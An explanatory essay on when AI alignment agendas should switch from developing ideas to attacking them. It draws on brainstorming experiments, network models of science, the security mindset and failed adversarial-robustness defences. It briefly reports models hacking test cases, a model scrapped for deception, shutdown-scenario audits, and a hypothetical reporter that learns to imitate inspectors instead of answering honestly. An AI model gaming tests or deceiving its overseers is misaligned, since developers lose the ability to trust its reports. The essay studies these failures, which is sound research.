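# Deciding when an alignment agenda should switch from exploratory to adversarial scrutiny

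## Exploratory and adversarial scrutiny of an alignment agenda

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A group working in the field usually has several half-formed ideas and few people who can criticise them well, and it has to decide when to stop developing those ideas and start trying to refute them. If it starts in the first month, it may abandon an idea that a little more work would have repaired, but if it waits three years, it may find that all its work since then depends on a mistake.

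Critics are scarce partly because the field is small. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey, put safety staff below 5% of the workforce at each of the five large AI companies it compared. When these people spend time attacking one idea, they have less time to develop others.

The alignment problem comes from how developers make modern AI systems. They train a large language model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on a measure that only stands in for what they want. The model can then learn to score well in a way that nobody intended. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was prone to hacking test cases by making a program pass its tests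 without making it work. Alignment is narrower than AI safety as a whole, since a system that does exactly what its developers want can still serve bad ends.

### Agendas and schemes

An alignment agenda is a research programme with a shared hypothesis about how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A candidate scheme is a specific method, algorithm or plan proposed within an agenda. Arb Research lists dozens of agendas and gives for most of them a "theory of change", a short account of how success would make AI safer. One agenda is based on the idea that powerful models may contain knowledge that their outputs do not reveal. If researchers could read this knowledge directly from a model's internals, they could supervise the model even when its outputs were deceptive or the task was too hard for people to check.

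Many schemes could be based on that hypothesis. One might train a small classifier on the model's internal signals, and another might train a second model to answer questions about the first. The agenda could survive the failure of either scheme, but every scheme in it would fail if models held no such knowledge in a readable form.

A critic can question a scheme or the hypothesis beneath it, and work on the scheme does not automatically test the hypothesis. *Disagreements about Alignment*, an essay on how the field might settle its internal disputes, uses "rowing" for pursuing work within an agenda and "steering" for examining whether the agenda's foundations are sound. Better tools for looking inside models, for example, would advance a plan that relies on them without showing that the plan would yield an aligned system. The essay cites Stuart Armstrong's work on ambitious value learning,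 the project of inferring human values from human behaviour, as an example of an attack on an agenda's foundations. Armstrong's argument cast doubt on whether this inference is possible under assumptions that had looked reasonable.

### The two kinds of scrutiny

Exploratory scrutiny is questioning that aims to develop a scheme. Researchers note flaws as they come up and repair them or set them aside for now. Adversarial scrutiny, or red-teaming, is a sustained attempt to show that a scheme fails, made by people who benefit if they succeed.

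| | Exploratory scrutiny | Adversarial scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's aim | To make the scheme clearer and better | To show that the scheme fails |
| The critic's reward | Credit for an improved version | Credit for a demonstrated failure |
| What happens to a flaw | The group repairs it or puts it on a list | The critic presses it until the scheme's defenders answer it or give up |
| What counts as finished | A new version, and a list of open questions | A flaw that the defenders cannot answer, or an agreed amount of effort without one |

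A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose an AI model runs a chemical plant, and the plant's engineers can no longer follow all of the model's decisions. A research group proposes training a second model, the reporter, to answer plain questions such as whether a certain valve is leaking. The reporter takes in the first model's activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an output. The group trains the reporter on several thousand questions that inspectors have answered by checking in person, and hopes it will also answer truthfully when inspectors can't check.

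During the exploratory months, a colleague reads the plan and asks whether the reporter could do well just by copying the pressure gauges. It could, so the group adds training cases with broken gauges. She then asks what the reporter will do when the first model relies on a concept the engineers have no word for. Nobody knows, but the group writes the question down and carries on, because it doesn't yet know whether the reporter works in simple cases. It also records her point that inspectors can be wrong. The colleague has done her job well, because the group now has a second version of the plan and three or four open questions.

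The group hires two outsiders for three months and promises them a bonus for any case where the first model has detected a leak but the reporter answers that there is none. The outsiders have no stake in a third version, and they go straight to the remark about inspectors. Training could produce a reporter that outputs what the first model has detected, or one that predicts what an inspector would conclude. Both give the same answer to every training question the inspectors got right, so the training gives no reason to expect the honest one. The outsiders build a simulated plant, hide a leak where inspectors never look, and wait until the first model has clearly begun to compensate for the lost pressure. The reporter answers that there is no leak. They then try the obvious fix for the group, training with more thorough inspectors, and find that the reporter fails again once they hide the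 leak better.

The colleague and the outsiders noticed the same thing, but she listed it as one item among several, while they treated it as the question that decides whether the scheme works.

The outcome depends on whether the flaw is repairable or fatal. A flaw is repairable if a later version of the scheme can remove it, as with the reliance on gauges, and fatal if no change can remove it while keeping the scheme's central idea. The reporter's imitation of inspectors would be fatal if every way of training on inspectors' answers left it in place. It would be repairable if, for example, an extra penalty during training made imitation harder to learn than honesty. The outsiders have shown that one repair fails, and perhaps they can show that five do, but that wouldn't show that every repair must fail. A group that drops the scheme at this point risks wrongful rejection, which means dropping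 a scheme that would have worked, either as it was or after repair. The risk is greater with young schemes, because the group often hasn't settled what the central idea is, so nobody can tell whether a given repair keeps it.

It is just as hard for the defenders to get a conclusive result. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects mathematical results on checking alignment, including Agarwal's on whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property across all possible inputs. The problem is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, so no fast general method is known. It is undecidable for architectures that can run any program, so no general method can exist. These results do not rule out checking particular restricted systems. For most schemes, though, attackers who find nothing stop when their time runs out, and how reassuring that is depends on how skilled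 they were and how long they had.

The switch is the decision to move most of an agenda's critical effort from exploratory to adversarial scrutiny. It need not be total. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, alternates between proposing ideas and trying to break them within a single project. A group can also keep developing a scheme without believing in it. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished pursuing a theory, which means working on it, from accepting it, which means treating it as true.

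### Why the timing is harder than in most sciences

Physicists who put off criticizing an idea can expect later experiments to expose some of its errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. They gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that a science can survive poor individual judgement as long as repeated testing corrects it. The paper argues that this correction works well in physics but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. It may not be safe to rely on it at all in alignment, because developers might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after they had deployed a misaligned system.

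Scrutinizing an alignment agenda is difficult largely because the systems it is meant for do not exist yet. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* starts from the problem of finding work to do today that will still be useful after AI development has radically transformed the world. Rival agendas often disagree about what will be true in that world, such as whether researchers will still be able to interpret a system's internals once it has passed human abilities. *Disagreements about Alignment* describes a spectrum of opinion on how much can be learned about stronger systems from present evidence. Optimists believe that a method that aligns today's systems will align stronger ones, and that alignment is an ordinary experimental science. Pessimists believe that success on today's systems provides no information about stronger ones.

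When a researcher would want to switch depends on where she stands on that spectrum. An optimist can rely on easy experiments on current models to find many of the flaws a critic would look for, so she has less reason to commission an attack early. To a pessimist, argument is nearly the only way to find flaws, and a flaw that nobody looks for stays hidden. But without experiments, an objection may also sound decisive when it is not, and the group cannot run the test that would answer it. The lack of experiments therefore makes it dangerous to attack late, but also makes an early attack more likely to reject a sound agenda.

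The optimists' case has become somewhat stronger. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports the view of Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, since progress between models has been smooth. Researchers also build "model organisms", toy settings in which they deliberately induce misalignment to see which remedies work. Leike and others quoted in the same article accept much of this but still hold that the hardest part, overseeing systems more capable than people, has not been addressed. A model organism could test the invented reporter on leaks that the experimenters planted, but could not easily test it on facts that no experimenter understands, which is the case the scheme is meant to handle.

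Researchers also disagree about what success would look like. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* sorts agendas by the core problems they could address, and labels its list "noncanonical", tied to one view of the field. It lists 24 agendas that could address the difficulty of specifying human values, and six that could address the reasons a goal-directed system has to resist shutdown or modification. The survey also notes which case an agenda targets. Monitoring a model's written reasoning targets the average case, while one theoretical agenda, which seeks formal explanations of how networks behave, aims for methods with worst-case guarantees. One hidden leak refutes the claim that a reporter never misleads, but barely weakens the claim that it is right most of the time. If the group has not said which claim it is making, the outsiders can win their bonus without settling whether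 the agenda has failed.

Some parts of the field have usable measures. Researchers at Anthropic noted in 2026 that public benchmarks exist for deception and for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). They contrasted these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge. The invented reporter is in the second group, so its designers could expect little help from a benchmark.

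The whole field was in roughly this position in late 2026. Measurements had improved, and people could still more or less check the models. OpenAI wrote in *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) that it could not claim progress without being able to measure it. It described fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, and explained where each falls short. Early that year, Leike called automated auditing the best available measure, though a very imperfect one. An auditing model puts the target model into a tempting scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave, and a separate model judges the transcript. By that measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly over six months in 2025. Leike nonetheless described the work so far as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the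 models produced.

This kind of auditing is adversarial, but it targets a trained model. A bad result shows that the model misbehaves, but not whether the scheme behind it was unsound or the developers carried it out badly.

### Attacking, abandoning and releasing

Switching to adversarial scrutiny means deciding to attack a scheme, which is a separate decision from abandoning it or releasing a model that uses it. To justify the switch, a group needs reason to think that a determined attack would now teach it more than further development would, but it does not need to suspect that the scheme is bad.

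A flaw justifies abandoning a scheme only if there is evidence that it is fatal or that repairing it would take more effort than the scheme is worth. Researchers can also abandon a scheme that no one has attacked. Gavin Leech, editor of the Arb Research survey, wrote in an earlier edition that the field's active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered it. This does not show that anyone refuted the old agendas, because people also leave a line of work when they run out of money or interest. Some of the abandoned work may have been sound.

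Release decisions concern a particular model, and companies usually make them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned, as The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported. The methods used to train that model could still be worth repairing. Companies may also require safety checks before the release stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treated full safety cases, the comprehensive arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, as a goal to work towards.

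For the chemical plant, the three decisions could fall years apart. The group might make the switch in March by deciding to send in its outsiders, learn about the inspectors, and spend another two years on repairs before succeeding or giving up. Throughout that time, the plant's owner might refuse to run anything based on the reporter's answers.

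## What early criticism does to new ideas

People who want to delay the switch usually argue that new ideas are too fragile to survive early criticism. Psychologists have tested parts of this argument since the 1950s, mostly on groups outside AI, and their results support it less than its popularity suggests.

### The case for holding criticism back

The best-known version comes from Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, list his four rules: produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, combine and improve others' ideas, and do not criticise. Osborn claimed that the average person who follows these rules thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. He justified the last rule, as Curhan quotes in *Improve Creative Brainstorming With Constructive Criticism*, by calling creativity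 "so delicate a flower" that it grows with praise and can easily die if people are discouraging.

Osborn wanted to postpone criticism, not abolish it. *In Defense of Brainstorming* quotes his book *Applied Imagination*, where he wrote that judgement must play an even larger part than imagination and described a list of ideas as a pool to screen and develop later. A brainstorming session is therefore a very small version of the switch from exploratory to adversarial scrutiny, with a first phase that lasts perhaps half an hour.

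Some alignment researchers have a similar custom. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss much of the field's early work, writers call a suggestion a "butterfly idea" when they want help developing it before anyone judges it. The label also helps the listener, who can explore the idea without seeming to agree with it or promising to act on it. But she may spend a week on a plan whose flaws she saw on the first day.

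A stricter proposal, meant for conversations about AI safety, has two modes, and the speakers announce when they switch. In the first, they only add ideas. In the second, they look for problems, including counterexamples, which are specific, coherent cases where a scheme does something it was meant to prevent. When they return to the first mode, they add assumptions to deal with the problems they found. A listener with doubts can ask whether the author wants criticism yet, and the author can postpone it until later in the week. Theoretical computer scientists already alternate between building algorithms and looking for barriers, as ARC does within its projects, but usually without a firm boundary. The reason for the boundary is psychological, and no experiment has yet tested whether it helps.

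*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, which Adam Shimi wrote in 2022 for the alignment company Conjecture, defends flawed ideas on different grounds. Shimi would not have bet on any existing alignment proposal, but he wanted more work on many of them. He stated his doubts about each of the field's agendas, then described what it had contributed anyway. For example, he disagreed with how ARC had posed the problem of eliciting a model's latent knowledge, and with every proposed solution. He still valued the work because it had pushed other people either to solve the problem or to explain why they thought it impossible. He also pointed to Copernicus, whose sun-centred astronomy at first predicted observations no better than Ptolemy's. He borrowed the investor Paul Graham's advice to ask what a weak-looking idea might turn into before listing its faults. The philosopher Imre Lakatos had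 asked for similar leniency towards young research programmes.

Readers of the essay raised several objections. One was that many ideas that looked like garbage at first really were garbage, and that Shimi had not said how to recognise the others. Another reader noted that a failed idea in ordinary science can succeed by solving a different problem, whereas alignment researchers need to solve alignment itself. A third pointed out that some problems in mathematics and computer science are unsolvable, which a community may be slow to discover if it always looks for the promise in a proposal. The first objection seems the most damaging, because a group deciding whether to protect new ideas from criticism needs to know roughly how often protected ideas succeed, and a list of famous successes doesn't show that.

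These arguments rely on different accounts of how criticism does harm. People who fear evaluation may think less freely, or they may keep their ideas to themselves. A group may also drop a whole scheme because of a sound objection to its current version, even though the flaw could be repaired. Nearly all the laboratory evidence is about fear and self-censorship.

### Fear of evaluation

Osborn's claim about groups failed its first test. In 1958 Taylor, Berry and Block compared four-person brainstorming groups with "nominal groups" of four people who worked alone. The experimenters pooled the ideas of each nominal group, counting duplicates once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many ideas as the brainstorming groups. Diehl and Stroebe collected 22 such comparisons. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference.

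Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why. In one of them, 36 psychology students worked alone, speaking their ideas into a microphone for 15 minutes on each topic. Some believed judges behind a one-way mirror were rating them, and others believed psychology classes would later watch them on video. Averaged over the four topics, students with no such audience produced about 47 ideas, and those with either kind of audience produced about 26. Fear of evaluation can reduce output even when people are told to speak freely.

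The next experiment applied the same threat to real groups as well as nominal ones. Among people who expected the experimenters to assess them individually, the threat lowered output from 102 ideas to 66 in nominal groups and from 52.5 to 40 in real groups. It had little effect among people who expected an assessment of the group as a whole. The threat did not explain why real groups produced fewer ideas than nominal groups, because the gap was large with or without it.

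Groups produced fewer ideas than people working alone mainly because only one member of a group can talk at a time. Diehl and Stroebe tested this with 60 students in sets of four. Three sets met as ordinary groups, and the other 48 students sat in separate rooms, most of them with lights that showed when another member of their set was speaking. Ordinary groups produced 56 ideas per set, while students who worked alone without lights produced 106. Students who could ignore the lights produced 103, but those who had to wait for the lights to go off produced between 38 and 46. Whether the waiting students could hear one another made no significant difference, which suggests that fear of others' opinions was not the main problem.

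The samples were small, with only three groups of four people per condition in the experiment with the lights, but the differences were large. A more serious limitation is that everyone worked under Osborn's rules, which forbid criticising anyone aloud, so the results concern the fear of being judged and leave open what spoken criticism does. They do suggest that a research group could take two easy precautions, by having people write down their ideas before they meet and by directing any assessment at the scheme rather than its author.

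### Telling people to criticise

Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues (2004), in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, tested spoken criticism more directly by reversing Osborn's rule. At the University of California, Berkeley, 260 women in 52 groups of five, with one member of each group only taking notes, had twenty minutes to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some groups received no further instructions. Others heard the usual brainstorming advice, including the warning not to criticise. The rest heard the same advice, except that it ended by telling them they "SHOULD debate and even criticize each other's ideas". The researchers repeated the experiment in France with 39 groups of students, who discussed congestion in Paris. After each session, participants wrote down any ideas they had held back and any new ones.

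| Average number of ideas | No extra instructions | Told not to criticise | Told to debate and criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per group, Berkeley | 19.78 | 23.65 | 24.82 |
| Per group, France | 15.50 | 18.29 | 21.00 |
| Per group, both samples | 17.91 | 21.23 | 23.1 |
| "Total production" per person, both samples | 5.79 | 6.85 | 7.44 |

In both countries, groups told to debate produced significantly more ideas than groups given no extra instructions. They did not differ significantly from groups that followed the no-criticism rule. At Berkeley the gap was about one idea per group.

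Debate did somewhat better than the no-criticism rule on "total production", which adds a quarter of the group's ideas to the ones each person wrote down afterwards. The advantage was marginal at Berkeley (p < .09), undetectable in France, and significant when the researchers combined the samples (p < .04). Even the combined result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated the four speakers in a group as separate cases, although they had influenced one another and shared part of their score.

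Jonah Lehrer's attack on brainstorming in *The New Yorker* made the experiment famous. *In Defense of Brainstorming* points out that the attack relied mainly on this experiment. The data support the claim that inviting criticism did not reduce the number of ideas in a short session, which is a problem for Osborn, who expected discouragement to do damage. The popular version can leave readers believing that groups that criticise produce more ideas than groups that don't. Nemeth and colleagues contributed to this misreading by calling the Berkeley difference in total production significant in their summary, although their own test found it only marginal.

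The study's closest measure of self-censorship was the number of ideas participants held back, and the results differed between the two samples. At Berkeley, people in the debate groups reported more unspoken ideas than people with no extra instructions, perhaps because they had thought of more. In France, people under the no-criticism rule reported fewer than people with no extra instructions, as Osborn would have predicted. The researchers counted ideas but didn't rate their quality, and they reported what the groups had been told but not how much criticism anyone voiced. They also warned against appointing a devil's advocate, since in their other experiments this stimulated less creative thought than real disagreement did.

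In *Cooperative Criticism*, Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta (2021) offer a way to reconcile Osborn with Nemeth. They ran 100 brainstorming sessions with people who had a stake in MIT's controversial expansion into Kendall Square in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They told about half the groups to be careful not to criticise and the other half to "feel free to criticize each other's ideas". They also varied the task. Cooperative groups only had to produce ideas, while competitive groups also had to pick one as the most promising. Walsh reports in *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?* that encouraging criticism in the cooperative groups led to 16% more ideas, which outside raters judged 17% more creative. In the competitive groups, it led to 16% fewer ideas, judged 23% less creative.

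The effect of criticism seems to depend on how people take it as well as on what the critic says. To check whether people in the competitive groups had simply made nastier remarks, the researchers ran a laboratory negotiation between a union and a company's management and gave every participant the same criticism. It still helped when two union representatives worked together and still hurt when a union representative was paired with a manager. The laboratory study also helps with an ambiguity in the field experiment, where having to choose a best idea gave groups something to compete over but also added the task of judging. The laboratory pairs differed in whose side they were on, and the pattern was the same.

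This matters for the prizes and funding rounds through which alignment researchers often get money. Suppose a funder invites ten groups to a workshop, asks them to comment on one another's schemes, and then gives a single large grant to the best. Every comment comes from a rival, so each group has reason to read an honest objection as an attempt to win. The funder could bring in commentators who are not competing, or collect the comments before announcing the competition. Applying Curhan and colleagues' findings here is a stretch, because they studied rivalry inside a group, and a team that competes with other teams may cooperate very well internally. Their sessions also measured how well people produced ideas, not how well they chose among them, which is what a funder has to do.

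Adversarial scrutiny is competitive by design, so if the result applies here, starting it while a group still needs new ideas would leave the group with fewer of them. The result gives no reason to postpone exploratory scrutiny, which is cooperative. In the chemical plant example, the colleague who asked about pressure gauges could start in the first week. The two outsiders with a bonus would do more harm at that stage, even if they raised the same objection as the colleague.

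### How a field can drop a good theory

A group that recovers from criticism can still lose its scheme if everyone else in the field decides that the approach is hopeless. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this possibility in simulations published in 2007 and 2010. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the simpler model with an example from medicine. Doctors can prescribe an old drug, which works half the time, or a new one, which is slightly better, though none of them knows this. In each round, every doctor uses the drug she thinks is better, sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with, and updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule. If a run of bad luck persuades all of them to go back to the old drug, nobody collects more evidence about the new one, and the mistake becomes permanent.

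In the 2010 version, researchers start without knowing how well either method works. Two numbers, α and β, describe what a researcher believes about a method, and she expects it to succeed with probability α/(α + β). After s successes in n trials, her estimate becomes (α + s)/(α + β + n). Suppose α is 3 and β is 2, so she expects success 60% of the time. If a batch of ten trials produces three successes, her estimate falls to 6/15, or 40%, and she will abandon the method for a rival she rates at 50%. A more stubborn colleague with α at 30 and β at 20 also starts at 60%, but the same batch lowers his estimate only to 33/60, or 55%, so he keeps using the method.

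Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results with groups arranged in a circle, where each member saw only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse method, because one unlucky batch of results could change everyone's mind at once. In the circle, somebody usually kept trying the better method long enough for the luck to even out. Stubborn beliefs protected groups in the same way, but groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a field needs "transient diversity", enough disagreement to keep several theories alive for a while but not forever.

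It is much less clear how often this happens outside the simulations. Zollman had made the better method succeed 50.1% of the time, against 50% for the other. When Rosenstock and colleagues widened that gap in groups of ten, the circle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points at 51% and vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups, while the extra time the circle needed grew. With 100 researchers, the circle found the better method in every run and the fully connected network in 99.12% of runs, but the circle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected network. Frey and Šešelja (2020), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed some of Zollman's simplifying assumptions, such as how scientists assess rival theories, and found that the effect of connectedness depended heavily on context. Šešelja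 (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, concludes that models like these show only how something could happen until someone validates them.

The advantage remains when there are few researchers, little data arrives at a time, and the rival theories are hard to tell apart. This sounds similar to alignment research, so the field can't dismiss the worry. Even under these conditions, Rosenstock and colleagues think hiding results is a poor remedy, since it deprives people of data when data is scarce. They would prefer that some researchers keep working on the less popular theory, or that the field have a rule about how much evidence it needs before giving up a theory. An alignment group could adopt such a rule by agreeing in advance, for example, to try three different repairs before abandoning a scheme.

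The model also includes only bad results that come from bad luck, which more trials would correct. A disappointing first experiment on a new training method may be like that, and so may a respected researcher's remark that an approach feels unpromising. A valid counterexample, such as the hidden leak in the chemical plant, differs in a way that matters for the switch, because no number of successful trials can undo it. The group can still wrongly assume that no repair exists, but more data of the same kind would not correct that mistake.

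Zollman's historical example has also been challenged. Two bacteriologists proposed in 1875 that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which is largely correct, but most doctors in the mid-twentieth century blamed acid. The usual account is that doctors gave up on the bacterial theory because of a large 1954 study, in which the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. His method could not reliably detect the relevant kind. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained some form of the word "acid". Almost nobody was working on the bacterial theory by then, so Palmer's study could hardly have caused doctors to abandon it.

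Radomski and colleagues do not claim to know exactly why doctors lost interest, but part of their history fits the worry about repairable flaws. Early supporters of the theory blamed the wrong microbes, and other researchers could not reproduce their results. One prominent supporter, Edward Rosenow, looked for the source of infection in the teeth and tonsils and recommended removing it surgically, but other doctors eventually rejected his theory. In alignment terms, several candidate schemes failed and the agenda disappeared with them, although its central idea was sound. Criticism was only part of the reason, since the acid theory also offered an apparently effective operation.

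Experiments with human groups give Zollman some support. The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports that densely connected groups do best on easy problems, where good solutions spread quickly, and sparser groups do better on harder ones with many tempting wrong answers. Groups whose members work apart at first and pool their findings gradually can outperform groups with any fixed arrangement. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many different methods of improving group problem solving work for the same reason, by widening the search or slowing agreement.

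A recent experiment with AI systems is harder to fit into this picture. In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of language models 100 problems in which they had to find a formula that fits some data, with 50 attempts per problem. Splitting the attempts among ten independent searches, instead of running one long search, reduced the error about fivefold on the scale the researchers averaged, though the typical gain was much smaller. Among teams of five, a ring in which each model read only its predecessor's latest answer, roughly the arrangement that did best for Zollman, did worse than five models working separately. Teams that shared everything did about as well as separate ones if the final answer could come from any point in the record, but clearly worse if it had to come from the last round. The researchers did not identify a mechanism, and differences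 in the variety of formulas did not explain the scores. The results suggest that a research group may benefit from keeping the schemes it has set aside where people can find them again.

### From twenty minutes to several years

Most of the experiments on criticism lasted fifteen to twenty minutes per topic. That is long enough to learn whether an instruction changes how many ideas people voice, and participants in the Kendall Square sessions also cared about the outcome. But the participants never had to develop an idea, hear that it had a serious flaw, and spend six months trying to repair it. Nobody found out whether a rejected suggestion about traffic would have worked, so these experiments could not have detected a wrongful rejection.

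Losing an idea can also do more harm in alignment research than in a brainstorming session. A brainstormer loses a minute's work and will probably have another idea. An alignment researcher may have spent a year on a scheme that only three people understand, and if she drops it, perhaps no one will pick it up. Repeated criticism could have other effects that can't be seen in a single session. The researcher might come to trust her critics and take their objections more easily, or she might get tired of defending the scheme and move to another field.

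A funder could learn more about the effects of early criticism by running an experiment on its own grants. It might take twenty early schemes and pay people to attack ten of them, chosen at random, after three months and the other ten after a year. It would then record which schemes the groups repaired, which they abandoned and what reasons they gave. With only twenty schemes, the funder could detect only a large difference, and the results would take years. It would also have to pay someone to try to make the abandoned schemes work, because otherwise it could not tell whether the groups were right to abandon them.

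## What is lost when the attack comes late

In the proposed grant experiment, ten groups would work for a year before anyone attacked their schemes. If one had a fatal flaw from the start, its group would spend most of the year on work that could not succeed. Some researchers argue that delay does worse damage, because a design nobody attacked while it was taking shape cannot become safe later, however much it is repaired.

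### The security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, makes this argument in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional conversation between a security expert and a philanthropist. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded. Yudkowsky credits the term "security mindset" to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, whose blog post *The Security Mindset* (2008) explains it with a toy ant farm. Instead of ants, the box held a card that the buyer could send to the manufacturer to get some by mail. Schneier's friend was surprised that a company would mail ants, while Schneier noticed that it would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

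Yudkowsky's expert uses arithmetic to explain why ordinary testing is not enough. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If it misbehaves on 10^100 of them, testing a billion random inputs every second would not turn up a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent adversary who understood the program might find one. Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from anything that selects strongly for particular outcomes, which includes human attackers and could include a training process. A scheme might therefore work in every ordinary experiment and fail as soon as something starts searching for its weak points.

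Many programmers can imagine attacks and block them, which Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia. Such a programmer might protect a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key. A programmer with the security mindset doesn't want to rely on nobody ever reading the file, so she stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that lets the computer check a password but not recover it.

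In a second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a company building trading drones plans to think about security once its prototype works. The expert replies that you can't "bolt onto software as an afterthought" the robustness it needs, because every part an attacker can reach, and every part that interacts with it, has to be sound. She expects a careful project to take at least two years or 50% longer than a careless one, whichever is less. But she accepts that fixing bugs as they appear is sensible for software that can't do much harm.

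In the chemical plant, a group with ordinary paranoia would hire more thorough inspectors, while one with the security mindset would look for a way to train the reporter that still works when inspectors are wrong. If no such method exists, it is better to find out before building anything else.

Yudkowsky's argument is more about who designs a system than about when outsiders attack it. His expert thinks an outside adviser would be nearly useless to the drone company and wants it to have a co-founder with the right habits of thought. A group could follow much of this advice during exploratory scrutiny by asking which assumptions a scheme relies on and whether it can do without them. The dialogues contain no data. One reader offered PayPal as a counterexample, because the company succeeded largely by fighting fraud that its founders had not expected. But PayPal could survive its early losses,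 and Yudkowsky is worried about systems whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

### What delay costs

The most obvious loss is wasted work, although a group can sometimes reuse tools and data from a failed scheme. Delay also gives other people time to start relying on the scheme. The plant's owner may lay off her inspectors because the reporter seems to do their job, and a student may start a thesis on the scheme. An objection that would have led to an awkward meeting if raised earlier now threatens these people's plans, so they have a reason to look for ways around it.

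A less visible loss comes from weak tests that everyone shares. Suppose twenty groups build reporters and check them against inspectors' answers, and all pass. A reporter that only imitates the inspectors would pass too, so twenty passes are no better evidence of honesty than one. On questions the inspectors got wrong, the imitator even scores better than an honest reporter. Groups that keep whichever design scores best will therefore drift towards imitation.

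### Defences that failed when others tested them

The clearest record of a field trusting weak tests comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers discovered the problem in deep neural networks in 2013 and have published many defences since. They test their own defences by searching for altered images that still fool the model. If they find none, the model may be robust, or the search may have been poor.

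In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The papers claimed that these defences worked even against an attacker who knew everything about the model. Seven shared a weakness, and Athalye and his colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly. They could not weaken the claims for the other two.

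The seven defences had passed their authors' tests because they made the model's gradient useless, sometimes without the authors intending it. The gradient indicates how the model's output will change if a pixel changes, and most searches for adversarial examples use it. The searches therefore failed even though adversarial examples still existed, and the authors mistook this failure for robustness. Some authors also tested too little. One team dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", and Athalye and colleagues then carried it out.

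One defence added a new way of encoding images to adversarial training, the established method of training a model on adversarial examples. The paper introducing it reported 80% accuracy under attack. In the re-test, accuracy fell to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves by itself, so the new encoding had made the model weaker. The two methods that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The paper on one of them had claimed only about 16% accuracy on a standard set of images, a figure it reached by attacking its own method properly.

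A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences were quickly shown by others to be wrong. They blamed this largely on the difficulty of evaluating security, and gave advice on doing it better.

Researchers began testing each defence against attacks designed for it, but this helped less than one might expect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers tested this way in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and defeated every one with existing techniques, although almost all of them had passed tests of this kind. The defences' developers had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting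 it to their own.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences, but they had picked the papers to illustrate a variety of ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. They did not choose the papers by result, however, and in all but one case the defence's authors acknowledged that the attack worked. Tramèr and colleagues also declined to call the underlying ideas worthless, since some version of them might still improve robustness. In the terms used here, they showed that the schemes had flaws but not that the flaws were fatal.

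This record complicates the simple advice to attack earlier. The teams in 2020 had attacked their own defences before publishing them, but those attacks were weak. People who have spent a year on a defence may be too ready to stop when their attack fails. The outside attacks were not very late, either. Athalye and colleagues released their results in February 2018, before the conference met, so few people can have built on those nine papers. The field lost time because new teams kept repeating the mistake for years.

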